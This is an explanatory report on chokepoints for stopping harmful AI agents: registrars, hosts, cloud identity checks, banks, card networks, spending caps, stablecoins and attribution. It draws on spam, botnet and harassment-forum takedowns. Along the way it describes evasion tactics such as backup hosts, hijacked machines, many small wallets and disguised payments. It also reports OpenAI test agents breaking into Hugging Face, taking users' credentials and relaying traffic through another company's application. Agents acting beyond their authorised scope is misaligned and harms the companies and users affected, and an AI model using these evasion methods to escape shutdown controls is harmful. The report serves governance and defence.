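Spammers also need web addresses for the shops they advertise, and in 2010 they bought many from the same few companies. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months and traced the companies behind the sites. One registrar, NauNet, had sold almost 40% of the advertised domains. One Romanian company hosted over 10% of the web servers, and more than 80% of the spam led to sites at 100 network addresses.

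Hosting companies and domain registrars were a weak chokepoint for spam because spammers could easily replace them. Domains cost less than a dollar each in bulk. About 900 registrars sold names under general endings such as .com, and spammers could choose among thousands of hosts and millions of hijacked machines. Far fewer banks were willing to take payments for spammers.

Liu and colleagues measured what happened when companies did act against spammers' domains. Their first case was a rule change for .cn, China's domain ending. For much of 2007 and 2008, a .cn name cost one yuan (about 15 US cents), and buyers faced few questions. On 14 December 2009 the registry began to require paper documents and restricted registrations by individuals. The lowest reported price rose to 69 yuan (about $10).

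Spammers stopped registering .cn names almost at once. They kept using .cn names in spam for another six weeks, probably because they had a stock of them, and then switched to Russian .ru names within about a week. The new rules stopped spammers from using .cn names, which was presumably what the .cn registry wanted, but the total volume of spam did not change.

The second case was more selective. In September 2010 eNom, a registrar with over 8% of the world market, agreed to work with LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies. LegitScript would identify customers running illegal pharmacies, and eNom would act against them under its own terms. Liu and colleagues had a list of 14,286 .com names that spam had advertised for pharmacies that autumn, of which 1,223 were registered with eNom. They checked what had become of those names by late January 2011:

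| Fate of the 1,223 eNom names | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Put on hold | 825 | 67% |
| Still active | 190 | 16% |
| Moved to another registrar | 151 | 12% |
| No longer listed | 57 | 5% |

Unlike the .cn names, most of these became useless to their owners. But eNom had sold only 9% of the names on the list, and it did not put most of the 825 on hold until 22 December, more than seven weeks after the researchers had finished collecting the spam that advertised them. In an earlier spam campaign, the average domain had been in use for less than six days, so eNom probably suspended many of the names after the spammers had finished with them. One pharmacy group also anticipated the suspensions and moved 100 names to another registrar within three days in October.

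Liu and colleagues concluded that individual registrars or registries would not reduce spam by acting alone while others still accepted spammers. They suggested that ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names worldwide, could require stricter registration everywhere, for example by requiring photo identification. Such a rule would also burden every honest buyer of a domain name.

### Conficker: a takedown that lasted

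Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer. It appeared in late 2008 and infected millions of machines. To receive orders, each machine calculated a new list of domain names every day and tried to contact them. Anyone who wanted to cut off the worm's operators had to block every name on the list, because the operators could calculate the same list and needed to register only one name to send orders.

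Researchers worked out how the Conficker worm generated its lists of domain names and began registering the names first. One small company, Support Intelligence, was buying 500 a day, initially with its own money. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a history written for ICANN, describes how this effort grew into the Conficker Working Group. Researchers predicted each day's names, and registries blocked them. ICANN put the two groups in touch and dealt with the contract terms and fees that stood in the way of blocking.

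The worm's creators responded by making the list longer. The first version produced 250 names a day under five endings. A version from February 2009 chose from more than 50,000 names a day under 110 endings, so the group needed help from registries worldwide. Blocking 99.9% of that list would still have left about 50 names free every day. The new version also let infected machines pass files directly to each other, without using domain names.

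The registries took part voluntarily, and some national ones refused to block names without a court order. Piscitello notes that even a one-day wait for a court order can undermine the response when the list of names changes daily. But he doubts that volunteers could keep this up indefinitely or handle several emergencies at once. In May 2010 he still described the containment as temporary.

The blocking of Conficker's domains lasted. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that the attackers had abandoned the botnet, although nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. It is hard to say how much the blocking contributed to this, since the attackers had other ways to reach at least some of the machines. They may have decided that the botnet was too dangerous to use while the FBI and Microsoft were watching it and there was a $250,000 reward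 for their capture.

A single suspension rarely does much to stop an offender who wants to carry on, so a host or registrar that acts against one has to expect to do so repeatedly. Mega-D's controllers could find another host after losing one, whereas Conficker's controllers faced people who blocked new domain names every day for months.

### Kiwi Farms

Spam and botnets are businesses, and their owners may give up when the costs get too high. The owner of Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members harass people, was determined to keep it going for reasons other than profit. In August 2022 one of its targets, a Canadian activist, began a campaign to make technology companies stop serving it. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) tracked what happened using all 10 million of the forum's public posts, its Telegram channels and estimates of its web traffic.

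The forum relied on Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from floods of hostile traffic. Cloudflare at first said it would rather act on a court order than on popular opinion, but a few days later it dropped the forum because it saw an immediate threat to life and thought the legal process was too slow. Other companies then dropped the forum too.

| Date in 2022 | Who acted | What they withdrew | Effect on the forum |
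|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Cloudflare | Protection from attacks | Activity fell by about 20%; users moved to a Russian address |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor | Protection from attacks | The Russian address went down |
| 15 September | DiamWall and the provider of the forum's .top name | Protection from attacks; a domain name | Completely offline from 19 to 26 September |
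| 23 October | Zayo and other large network providers | Routes to the forum | Completely offline from 23 to 29 October |

None of these companies acted under a court order. Their effort, which Vu and colleagues think was probably the most extensive of its kind by industry, kept the forum fully offline for about two weeks in total. Cloudflare's announcement gave the forum publicity, and visits briefly rose by around half. While the forum was down, its users talked on Telegram, and they came back quickly whenever it returned.

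At the end of 2022, the forum's posts, active users and traffic were all at about half their earlier levels. About 87% of casual users had left, but only half of the core members had. The forum later regained its old level of activity at one point. In mid-2023 it moved mainly to the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. The campaigners had lost interest long before then, and had largely stopped tweeting about the forum within weeks of the first shutdowns.

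The owner kept the forum going by replacing his suppliers one after another. When the companies that protected it from attacks dropped him, he built his own defence, and he eventually moved the forum to a hosting company he had founded. He already had experience of losing suppliers, because hundreds of hosts had turned the forum away between 2014 and 2019. When a registrar dropped it in 2021, the site stayed up because the registrar gave it 14 days to find another.

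An AI agent could do much of this work for its operator without tiring. Losing casual users is also less of a problem for most agents than it was for Kiwi Farms, which lost visitors who did not bother to look for its new address. A fake shop would lose customers in the same way, but an agent that breaks into other people's computers does not need visitors.

### What it costs an agent to move

An agent that uses a hosted model needs very little computing power of its own. The model runs on the provider's machines, while the agent's own software mostly exchanges text with the model and carries out its instructions. A cheap rented server or an old laptop can run that software.

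The fraudster from the earlier examples has an agent that earns $400 a day, and a small server costs $10 a month (all prices and earnings here are invented). If the host suspends the server, the fraudster rents another and restores a backup within an hour. That costs $10 for the server and about $17 in lost income. The host may well spend more than $27 on the employee who reads the complaint. If the fraudster has no backup, the agent also loses its saved work and passwords, which may be a greater loss than the server.

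A large open-weight model is much harder to move. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter needs one byte. The operator needs at least eight specialised processors working together if each holds 140 gigabytes. At $3 per processor per hour, that comes to $576 a day. A single such agent earns less than that, but the same machine can serve many agents at once. If the fraudster runs 20, they earn $8,000 a day in total.

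If the cloud company closes the account and a competitor offers the same machine within an hour, the fraudster loses about $330. If every company that rents out such machines takes three days to check a new customer's identity, the fraudster loses $24,000 in income and saves about $1,700 in rent. If they all refuse service, the fraudster has to buy the processors or use a smaller model. Identity checks therefore matter more for large models than for small servers, but only if most companies that rent out suitable machines do them.

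This problem mostly doesn't apply to smaller open-weight models. A model with 30 billion parameters, each compressed to half a byte, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer at home. The operator can run it without a cloud company but gives up some capability.

An operator can also keep copies of an agent at several hosts, and Perez argues that a stop at one point may leave the agent's activity running elsewhere. He proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where someone could halt it, and emergency powers for authorities to order a stop at the infrastructure level. The emergency powers would help with domestic hosts that are slow or unwilling to act, but would do little about a bulletproof host abroad unless a domestic network provider could cut it off.

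### Identity checks for cloud customers

US governments have considered such checks for years, mainly to stop foreign hackers and to keep advanced chips from China. The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer who opens or keeps an account. According to the law firm Crowell, the companies would also have had to ensure that their foreign resellers ran similar checks, and to report certain work on large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The proposal was not yet binding in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

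*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in June 2026, that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Haslam (2026), in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule in November 2026 against using rented computing to get round the limits on chip exports. According to V³ Aware's *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers*, the new rules require overseas data centres to identify their users.

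The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, renewed his call in December for a law requiring cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI and to report suspicious behaviour. Microsoft sells cloud computing itself, and a cloud company that screens its customers risks losing some of them to competitors that don't. A legal duty would remove that disadvantage, at least among American companies.

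Proposals differ in what cloud companies must find out about their customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes checks on a customer's identity, its ultimate owners, its key staff and the stated purpose of its work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have companies check customers against international watchlists and refuse large amounts of computing to anyone they have not verified.

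Many of these schemes apply only above a threshold of computing power, because their authors are worried about people training dangerous models. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for each customer's use:

computing used = peak operations per second × share of the peak actually used × seconds of use × number of processors

The fraudster's agent would use very little computing power by this measure. Suppose each of its eight processors can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that rate for 30 days. Together they would perform about 8 × 10^21 operations. The October 2023 US executive order on AI set its reporting threshold for training most models at 10^26 operations, which the processors would take about a thousand years to reach. A threshold low enough to cover the fraudster would also cover a great many ordinary businesses. Checks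 on every new account, like those in the 2024 proposal, would cover the fraudster's machine and even the $10 server, but only if the customer was foreign and the host American.

The reporting would also be too slow to catch harm by agents. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that cloud companies submit their totals twice a year. That may be often enough to notice a company secretly training a large model, but an agent could finish a fraud or a break-in months before anyone read the report.

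Customers can also split their work between several companies so that no single company sees all of it. Both *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* raise this problem, and the latter suggests having cloud companies share their data. Splitting is even easier for a group of agents than for a training run, because the processors in a training run have to exchange data constantly, while twenty agents each running their own fraud hardly need to communicate.

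Cloud companies might instead look for suspicious patterns of use without inspecting the content of their customers' work. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses this approach for tasks that are easy to misuse and need a lot of computing, such as searching software for security flaws. It suggests that such use probably won't stay unusual enough to stand out. It also notes objections that identity checks on cloud customers would conflict with privacy rules.

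Resellers could get around these checks in the same ways they already do at model providers. The checks would still add cost and delay, and give investigators a name to start from.

### Hijacked machines

Criminals can avoid hosting companies by using other people's computers. Levchenko and colleagues describe spammers who put thousands of hijacked machines in front of their real server, so that anyone who traced the website found only the victims' computers. An agent could hide its traffic in the same way. It could also run on the hijacked machines, since an agent that uses a hosted model needs little computing power of its own.

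Identity checks on hosting customers don't help here, because the only customer is the computer's innocent owner. An internet provider can disconnect the owner, but that cuts off a victim and leaves the operator with many other machines. The alternative is to clean the machines, which has gone badly in the past. Asghari and colleagues compared how quickly Conficker disappeared from different countries and found no evidence that national clean-up campaigns had made a difference, even though the attackers had left and nobody was trying to keep the machines infected. The Register (2015) reports that about 284,000 of the Conficker machines also carried GameOver Zeus, another botnet that had already been shut down, which suggests that owners who miss one infection may miss others.

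Few hijacked home computers have processors suitable for running the largest open-weight models. A criminal who wants to run one of these models can steal a business's cloud account instead. The cloud company then has the victim's verified name on file, not the criminal's. The business may discover the theft fairly quickly, because it will get a bill for computing it never used.

When an agent on a hijacked machine calls a hosted model, the model provider can cut it off by closing the account it uses. But an operator who installs a small open-weight model on hijacked machines needs neither a model provider nor a hosting company. In that case, the machines' owners, their internet providers or the companies that the agent tries to deal with have to stop the operator.

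## Banks, card networks and digital wallets

An operator who runs an agent for profit needs a way to get paid, even if they don't need a model provider or a hosting company. Banks and card networks can cut off a fake shop's income without knowing where its agent runs or which model it uses. Cutting off payments was a stronger control against spam than suspending web addresses, because spammers found banks much harder to replace.

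### How a card payment works

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes five parties to a card payment. The cardholder has a card from an issuing bank, and the merchant has an account at an acquiring bank, which collects card payments for it. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects the two banks.

When a customer enters a card number, the merchant passes it to the acquiring bank, which uses the card network to ask the issuing bank to approve the payment. The issuing bank can see the amount, the country, the acquiring bank and a code for the merchant's type of business. If it approves, it sets the money aside and typically transfers it about a day later.

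A customer can often dispute a payment many months later, and if the merchant has disappeared by then, the acquiring bank, which collects payments for the merchant, has to cover the refund. Banks therefore charge high-risk merchants more. These merchants might pay 10% or more of each sale, while an ordinary shop might pay under 2%. Banks also commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and the merchant can lose all of that money if someone reports a crime.

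This liability gives an acquiring bank a reason to care what its customers do. A hosting company, by contrast, usually doesn't have to refund the victims when a customer runs a fake shop.

### From test purchase to closed account

Around 2011, the owners of software and drug brands began using this liability against counterfeiters. A brand owner would first buy something from a counterfeiter's shop. The issuing bank's record of the purchase showed which acquiring bank had collected the money and for which merchant account, details that the shop's website didn't show.

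The brand owner then sent this evidence to the card network, which told the acquiring bank to deal with the merchant or face a fine. Fines rose with each further violation, and a bank that kept ignoring complaints could eventually lose the right to open merchant accounts. That would cost the bank far more than one customer was worth, so it had good reason to close the merchant's account.

Visa made these threats more serious in June 2011, when it classed online pharmacies as high-risk and raised its fines. It also required banks that signed up new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital. None of this required a court order, but brand owners and payment companies had agreed on the complaint process in talks with the White House's coordinator for intellectual property enforcement.

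### Three banks behind most of the spam

Spammers mostly advertised shops run by organisations called affiliate programmes, which took the payments, arranged delivery and paid the spammers a commission of 30 to 50% on each sale. A programme that lost its bank could no longer pay any of its spammers.

Levchenko and colleagues tried to make 120 purchases from shops advertised in spam, using prepaid Visa cards, to find out which banks handled the shops' card payments. The bank that issued the cards approved 76 of the purchases and gave the researchers the records. The records showed only 13 acquiring banks, and three of them served over 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, software and replica goods in the study. Azerigazbank, in Azerbaijan, served more than 60%.

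The 95% figure measures how much spam led to shops using each bank, not those shops' sales. It also assumes that all shops in a programme used the same bank. The purchases supported this assumption, with two small exceptions.

Unlike a domain name, a merchant account was slow to replace. Opening one directly with a bank took days or weeks, and the researchers couldn't find a middleman who would provide one in less than five days. They kept buying from the main programmes for another four months. Many of the programmes changed banks in that time, but only one bank was new to the researchers.

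Levchenko and colleagues doubted that pressure on the acquiring banks would work quickly enough. They suggested that American issuing banks should instead refuse certain types of payment to banks known to serve spammers. A few test purchases could update the list of those banks faster than spammers could find new ones. American issuers already refused some online gambling payments in a similar way.

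### What happened after complaints

McCoy and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, then studied what pressure on acquiring banks achieved. They followed 40 programmes over two years, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software. They attempted 676 orders and completed 429, which went through 30 banks. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints by brand owners, with dates.

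In all but a few cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then looked at where the programme's next successful purchase went, and compared this with cases where an account fell out of use without a complaint.

| Accounts that fell out of use | Number | Next purchase at the same bank | Next purchase at a different bank | No further successful purchase |
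|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, no complaint | 185 | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| All, complaint | 48 | 10% | 69% | 21% |
| Pharmacies, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacies, complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Programmes that lost an account after a complaint usually had to leave the bank. They were only slightly more likely to stop taking payments altogether, and that difference comes entirely from software. Among pharmacies, the share with no further successful purchase was lower after a complaint. The numbers are small. The 38% for software is six accounts out of 16, and the 13% for pharmacies is four out of 32.

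The comparison was also not randomised. Brand owners chose their targets and may have picked larger programmes that had other banks ready. Of the 33 programme accounts that moved to a different bank after a complaint, 13 moved to an account the researchers had already seen in use. In November 2011, just as the campaign against software sellers began, an unrelated banking crisis affected a Latvian bank that served several of them. Some shops had also learned to recognise the researchers, so a failed purchase doesn't always mean a shop had lost its bank.

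Messages from inside the trade suggest that the software campaign did damage. One programme told its advertisers in late November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. A forum user soon reported that all the software programmes had closed, although McCoy and colleagues found two that kept their banks. They think the campaign worked because one large software company complained about every programme and then about every new account, so a bank that took on such a customer could expect trouble almost immediately.

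Drug companies' complaints were less thorough, and the pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable. Most of the pharmacies stayed in business, but with difficulty. In March 2012, one of their advertisers wrote that "Visa is burning us with napalm".

### How the shops adapted

Because every complaint began with a test purchase, shops tried to avoid selling to investigators. Fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned buyers to confirm orders. Others asked for a driving licence or a prescription, or blocked cards from banks they associated with investigators. These measures also put off real customers. After one programme started asking new customers for photo identification, an advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

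Only the owner of a brand could complain about counterfeits of it, so two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products and continued to sell everyone else's. Some pharmacies similarly replaced Viagra with unbranded versions of the same drug.

Merchants also disguised what they were selling. In 2010, nearly 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the correct business code. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes, almost half carried a false one, such as the code for a grocery shop, and in the last two months of the study the share was closer to 70%. Blocking payments by business code, as Levchenko and colleagues had suggested, would have missed the miscoded payments.

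Some programmes laundered payments by passing them through another business's account. One software seller used the account of a Spanish car rental agency. This was risky because anyone could report such accounts, and many banks closed them as soon as they found out. Payment laundering later became a service that shops could buy. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes companies that processed cards for counterfeit shops, filtered out test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. By then, the shops needed these companies to stay profitable.

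Programmes that lost their card accounts tried bank transfers, Western Union, PayPal and Bitcoin, but these worked much less well than cards. The software sellers' attempts all seem to have failed, presumably because few people who wanted cheap software would go to that much trouble. A fraudster's agent might do better if it can talk each victim through an unfamiliar payment.

### What losing a bank costs

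Consider a counterfeit shop that sells $33,000 of goods a day and keeps $20,000 after costs (these figures are invented). Its bank holds back 10% of sales for 90 days, so it has about $300,000 of the shop's money at any time. If the bank closes the account and keeps this money, and the shop needs 21 days to find another bank, the total damage is:

21 days × $20,000 + $300,000 = $720,000

If a registrar suspends the shop's web address instead, the shop can switch to a new one in ten minutes. It loses about $139 in income and pays $1 for the new address, or about $140 in total. A complaint to the card network can do thousands of times as much damage, and it takes only staff time and a test purchase costing a few tens of dollars.

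But even repeated closures might not end the business. If enforcers close every new account after 30 days, the shop trades for 30 days out of every 51. In each 51-day cycle, it makes $600,000 and loses about $100,000 in money held back, which leaves an average of almost $10,000 a day. That is about half of what it made before, but may still be enough to keep the shop going. To shut it down, enforcers have to close accounts much faster or, as in the software campaign, make banks unwilling to open them.

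A shop with a second bank ready avoids the 21-day gap and loses only the $300,000. An AI agent could help its operator most by preparing applications for dozens of shell companies at once and keeping several accounts in reserve, though it can't speed up a bank's own checks.

The evidence from spam applies best to agents that run shops, though it may be harder to find someone to complain about them. The software company kept making test purchases because the counterfeits competed with its own products. If a fake shop takes $50 from each of a thousand people and delivers nothing, there may be no one with as much reason to pursue it. Its victims can dispute their payments, and enough disputes will draw the bank's attention, but by then the operator may have opened another account.

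### Limits on what an agent can spend

Agents also pay for things, and payment companies have been building controls for this. Four are common, and each leaves some mistakes uncovered.

| Control | How it works | What it can prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated credential | The agent gets a token that stands in for the card, and never sees the card number | The agent giving the card number to a fake website | The agent using the token for the wrong purchase |
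| Spending cap | The payment company refuses charges above a set total | The agent repeating a purchase hundreds of times | A bad purchase below the cap |
| Merchant limit | The token works only at certain merchants | Payments to a fraudster's shop | The wrong item from an approved shop |
| Revocation | The user cancels the token and keeps the card | Purchases after the user notices a problem | Purchases before that |

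Stripe Projects, a service from the payment company Stripe, shows how the first two work. An agent can use it to open a Cloudflare account, buy a domain name and put a website online (Cloudflare, 2026). Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never handles the card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider, so if it gets stuck in a loop buying $12 domain names, it can buy eight before Stripe refuses the next one.

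The user can change the cap. According to Prisma, a database company that sells through the service, users can set a monthly limit for each provider or a single limit for everything. Prisma rejects any upgrade that would exceed the limit before changing anything. The single limit can matter a great deal because charges add up across providers. Banna counts 49 providers in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, so an agent that spent $100 a month with each would spend $4,900 a month in total.

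Mastercard wants agents to pay with tokenised versions of the card the customer has chosen, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which Cloudflare (2025) helped to develop, uses signed requests to let a shop check which agent is visiting and what it intends to do. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a digital record, called a mandate, of what the agent may buy. In a dispute, the mandate can help to show whether the agent exceeded its instructions.

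These systems are in commercial use on a small scale. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners live in October and expected to double that number within months, though its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, still called the business "very small". Research that Mastercard cited in July put agents' share of online purchases worldwide at 0.4% by number and 0.2% by value, so the average agent purchase was worth about half the average online purchase. McInerney had said in September that people were using AI to shop but not yet letting agents control payments, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). Visa released a new version of its wallet for agents, Visa CLI, in November.

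Spending caps mainly protect an honest operator from their own agent. They do much less to protect other people from a dishonest operator, who can raise the cap, open several accounts or give the agent an ordinary card number. The bank may then be unable to tell that an agent made the payment, as when Perplexity's Assistant uses a card stored with Amazon.

Services like Stripe Projects may weaken other controls. An agent that can open a hosting account and buy a domain by itself can replace both after a suspension. At the prices in the earlier examples, a new server and domain name cost $20, well within a $100 cap. However, Stripe knows the customer behind each purchase and could close that customer's account if the hosting company complained.

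### Finance as an off-switch

In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), Denton proposed that authorities use access to money to control agents more generally. Denton works on payments at the Bank of England but wrote in a personal capacity. He argues that there is often no single place to switch off an agent that runs across several companies and countries. But if agents come to rely on Visa, Stripe and the banks, withdrawing those services could serve as a "kill switch".

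He argues that payments are easy to count, observe and block, and that most of them pass through a few large institutions. Governments already use these institutions to enforce sanctions and rules against money laundering. This enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it makes unwanted activity difficult enough. Authorities could also relax the restrictions if agents turned out to be less dangerous than they feared.

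Denton suggests a two-tier system that leaves people's own accounts alone and restricts those that agents control. He lists five possible measures:

- compulsory registration of agents' wallets
- tighter management of the APIs that agents use to make payments
- limits on what agents may buy and how much they may spend
- alerts for unusual payments
- powers, prepared in advance, to cut agents off in high-risk situations

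The two tiers depend on knowing which accounts agents control. An honest business would register its agent's wallet, but a fraudster would open an account in a person's name and let the agent use it. Banks could look for signs of automation, such as payments at all hours, but many people already use software to pay their bills.

Spending limits also need to be tight to prevent small mistakes. Denton mentions a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. A cap of $100 a month would have allowed that purchase, as would a rule limiting the agent to groceries. Preventing it would have required the user to approve every payment, which removes much of the convenience of having an agent.

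### Stablecoins

Agents can also pay with stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep the same value as an ordinary currency such as the dollar. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) describes how this works under x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. An agent requests something from a server, such as data. The server replies with a price, a payment address and a list of the coins it accepts. The agent's wallet signs the payment, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) records it, and the server sends the data. The agent needs no account with the seller and no human approval.

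By September 2026, agents had made over 165 million payments this way, worth more than $50 million in total, or about 30 cents each on average. On Base, Coinbase's own blockchain, 87% of payments were for ten cents or less. Cards are a poor fit for such small sums because the fee on a three-cent payment could be more than three cents.

The largest category of spending was access to AI models. This could become a problem for model providers, who rely on accounts to control who uses their models. A company that sells model access through x402 may know only a customer's wallet address, and a customer who loses access can return with a new one.

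Denton anticipates the objection about cryptocurrency and gives two answers. The first is that most economic activity still runs on ordinary money, so people have to convert their coins at an exchange, which can check their identity. This should work fairly well against fraudsters, who eventually want to spend their earnings on rent and food. It works less well against an agent that only needs to buy things. An operator can buy $100 of stablecoins, which looks like any other small purchase to the exchange, and the agent can use them to make a thousand ten-cent payments. As more companies accept stablecoins for computing and data, an agent will also be able to spend what it earns without using an exchange.

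Denton's other answer is that even decentralised systems tend to develop a few large players, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers, which could act as chokepoints. He seems to be right about the concentration. *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that one stablecoin, USDC, accounts for 98.8% of agents' payments. Its issuer, Circle, can freeze coins held at a particular address. About 84% of x402 payments took place on Base.

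So agents' stablecoin payments are even more concentrated than spammers' card payments were. But the three banks mattered because a spammer needed days or weeks to replace one and could lose a large sum. An agent can create a new wallet in seconds for free. If it spreads $500 over 100 wallets, freezing one costs it $5, and it can keep paying from the other 99.

A freeze would do more damage if it hit the wallet that funds all the others, or one where a fraudster collects the proceeds. Investigators can look for these wallets on the public ledger, but that takes time, and the operator can move the money in the meantime. Operators who expect freezes can also switch to a different coin. At present that would limit what their agents could buy, since nearly all the trade is in USDC. Switching would become easier if sellers began to accept several coins.

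### Harm that needs no income

All these controls depend on the operator wanting to earn money or needing to spend a lot of it. Someone who uses an agent to harass a former partner or delete a company's files may not need to do either. If they are cut off, they then lose no income and bear only the cost of replacing the service. The owner of Kiwi Farms kept replacing suppliers for reasons other than profit, and someone running an agent out of spite could do the same much more cheaply.

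Denton writes that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale". This is plausible for an agent that has to hire people or buy advertising, but less convincing for one that breaks into computers, because it may not have to buy anything once it is running. The group that used Claude for espionage was after data, and a state that sponsors such a group can fund it even if the attacks bring in no money.

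Cutting off payments may also come too late to stop an agent that has already paid for what it needs. If an operator rents a server for a month and their bank blocks their card on the second day, the server can keep running for another four weeks unless the hosting company steps in. A spending cap also won't stop an honest operator's malfunctioning agent from sending thousands of abusive emails through a free account.

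Payment controls can still limit agents that need a lot of computing power. The eight-processor machine in the earlier example costs $24 an hour, so a cap of $100 a month would allow about four hours of use. An agent trying to make many copies of itself on such machines would quickly reach the cap. But a saboteur who runs a smaller model on a gaming computer at home pays only for electricity.

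## Tracing an agent to the person or company behind it

In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company detected and stopped the intrusion but didn't find out whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of automated actions over a weekend. From records of more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face could tell what the agents had done and which credentials (passwords and access keys) they had reached, but not which model they ran on, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight. The company reported the attack to law enforcement.

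The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The dates below come from Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, source unknown |
| 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
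| 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about a test, which nobody yet linked to Hugging Face |
| 20 | The two companies compared evidence and found that it matched |
| 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

Perez's figure of four days for tracing the intrusion covers the time from Hugging Face's disclosure to 20 July. That date was nine days after the intrusion began, but only one day after OpenAI's own alert.

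OpenAI's staff made the match when they found some of Hugging Face's credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they told Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response to the attack. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. A server name is a useful clue but doesn't prove who is responsible, because attackers often send their traffic through other people's machines. These agents had relayed some of their traffic through an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal.

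OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion before the companies connected it to OpenAI's tests. But Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems. OpenAI had to stop the tests that produced them, which it did after investigating the alert.

This case was easier than most because OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider, so it held all the logs, and because it came forward voluntarily. A criminal who read Hugging Face's disclosure would have kept quiet. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

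### Two halves of the evidence

A victim's record of what an agent did and a model provider's record of the agent's model calls normally contain nothing that links them. Hugging Face didn't know which provider to ask to search its logs, or what to tell it to look for.

The accounts in a victim's records can also lead investigators to the wrong people. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. An investigator who assumed the account owners were behind the attack would have accused people who had nothing to do with it.

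Chocron and colleagues use the term "agent attribution" for connecting an agent's actions to its operator. They accept that investigators can already do this for single incidents by combining platform records, server logs, payments and court orders, and that human attackers are hard to trace for the same reasons as agents. They are concerned about the number of cases, since each one needs its own investigation across several organisations. One scam agent can talk to hundreds of victims, each of whom sees only an invented persona.

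### Binding an agent to a legal person

Another option is to attach an identity to the agent in advance rather than investigate afterwards. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this: identity binding, certification and agent IDs. These can apply to a single running copy of an agent, with its own user, memory and tools, because two people may use the same product for very different purposes.

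Identity binding links an agent or its actions to an existing legal person. Someone first checks who the person or company is, then connects that identity to the agent. Chan and colleagues compare this to number plates, which connect cars to drivers through a registry. For example, an agent's internet phone calls could carry a tag linked to whoever controls the agent. Others may share responsibility with the linked party. If an employee uses an agent at work, the company and a manager who reviews the agent's actions may also be partly to blame.

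| Tool | What it provides | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | A link to a person or company whose identity someone has checked | This call came from an agent that Ana Silva controls | Whether Silva wanted the call, or someone stole her account |
| Certification | A claim about the agent that someone can verify and later revoke | This agent cannot spend money without approval | Whether the claim still holds after the operator changes the agent's software |
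| Agent ID | A record that identifies one running copy and collects information about it | This is copy 4821 of a travel agent, with the following certificates | Whether the information is true, if nobody has verified it |

Rules made for other purposes already link some agents to a person or company. A bank has to identify its customers, so it can usually connect an agent's payments to an account holder. Many websites have only a username, however, and Chan and colleagues point out that agents dealing directly with each other have no comparable system.

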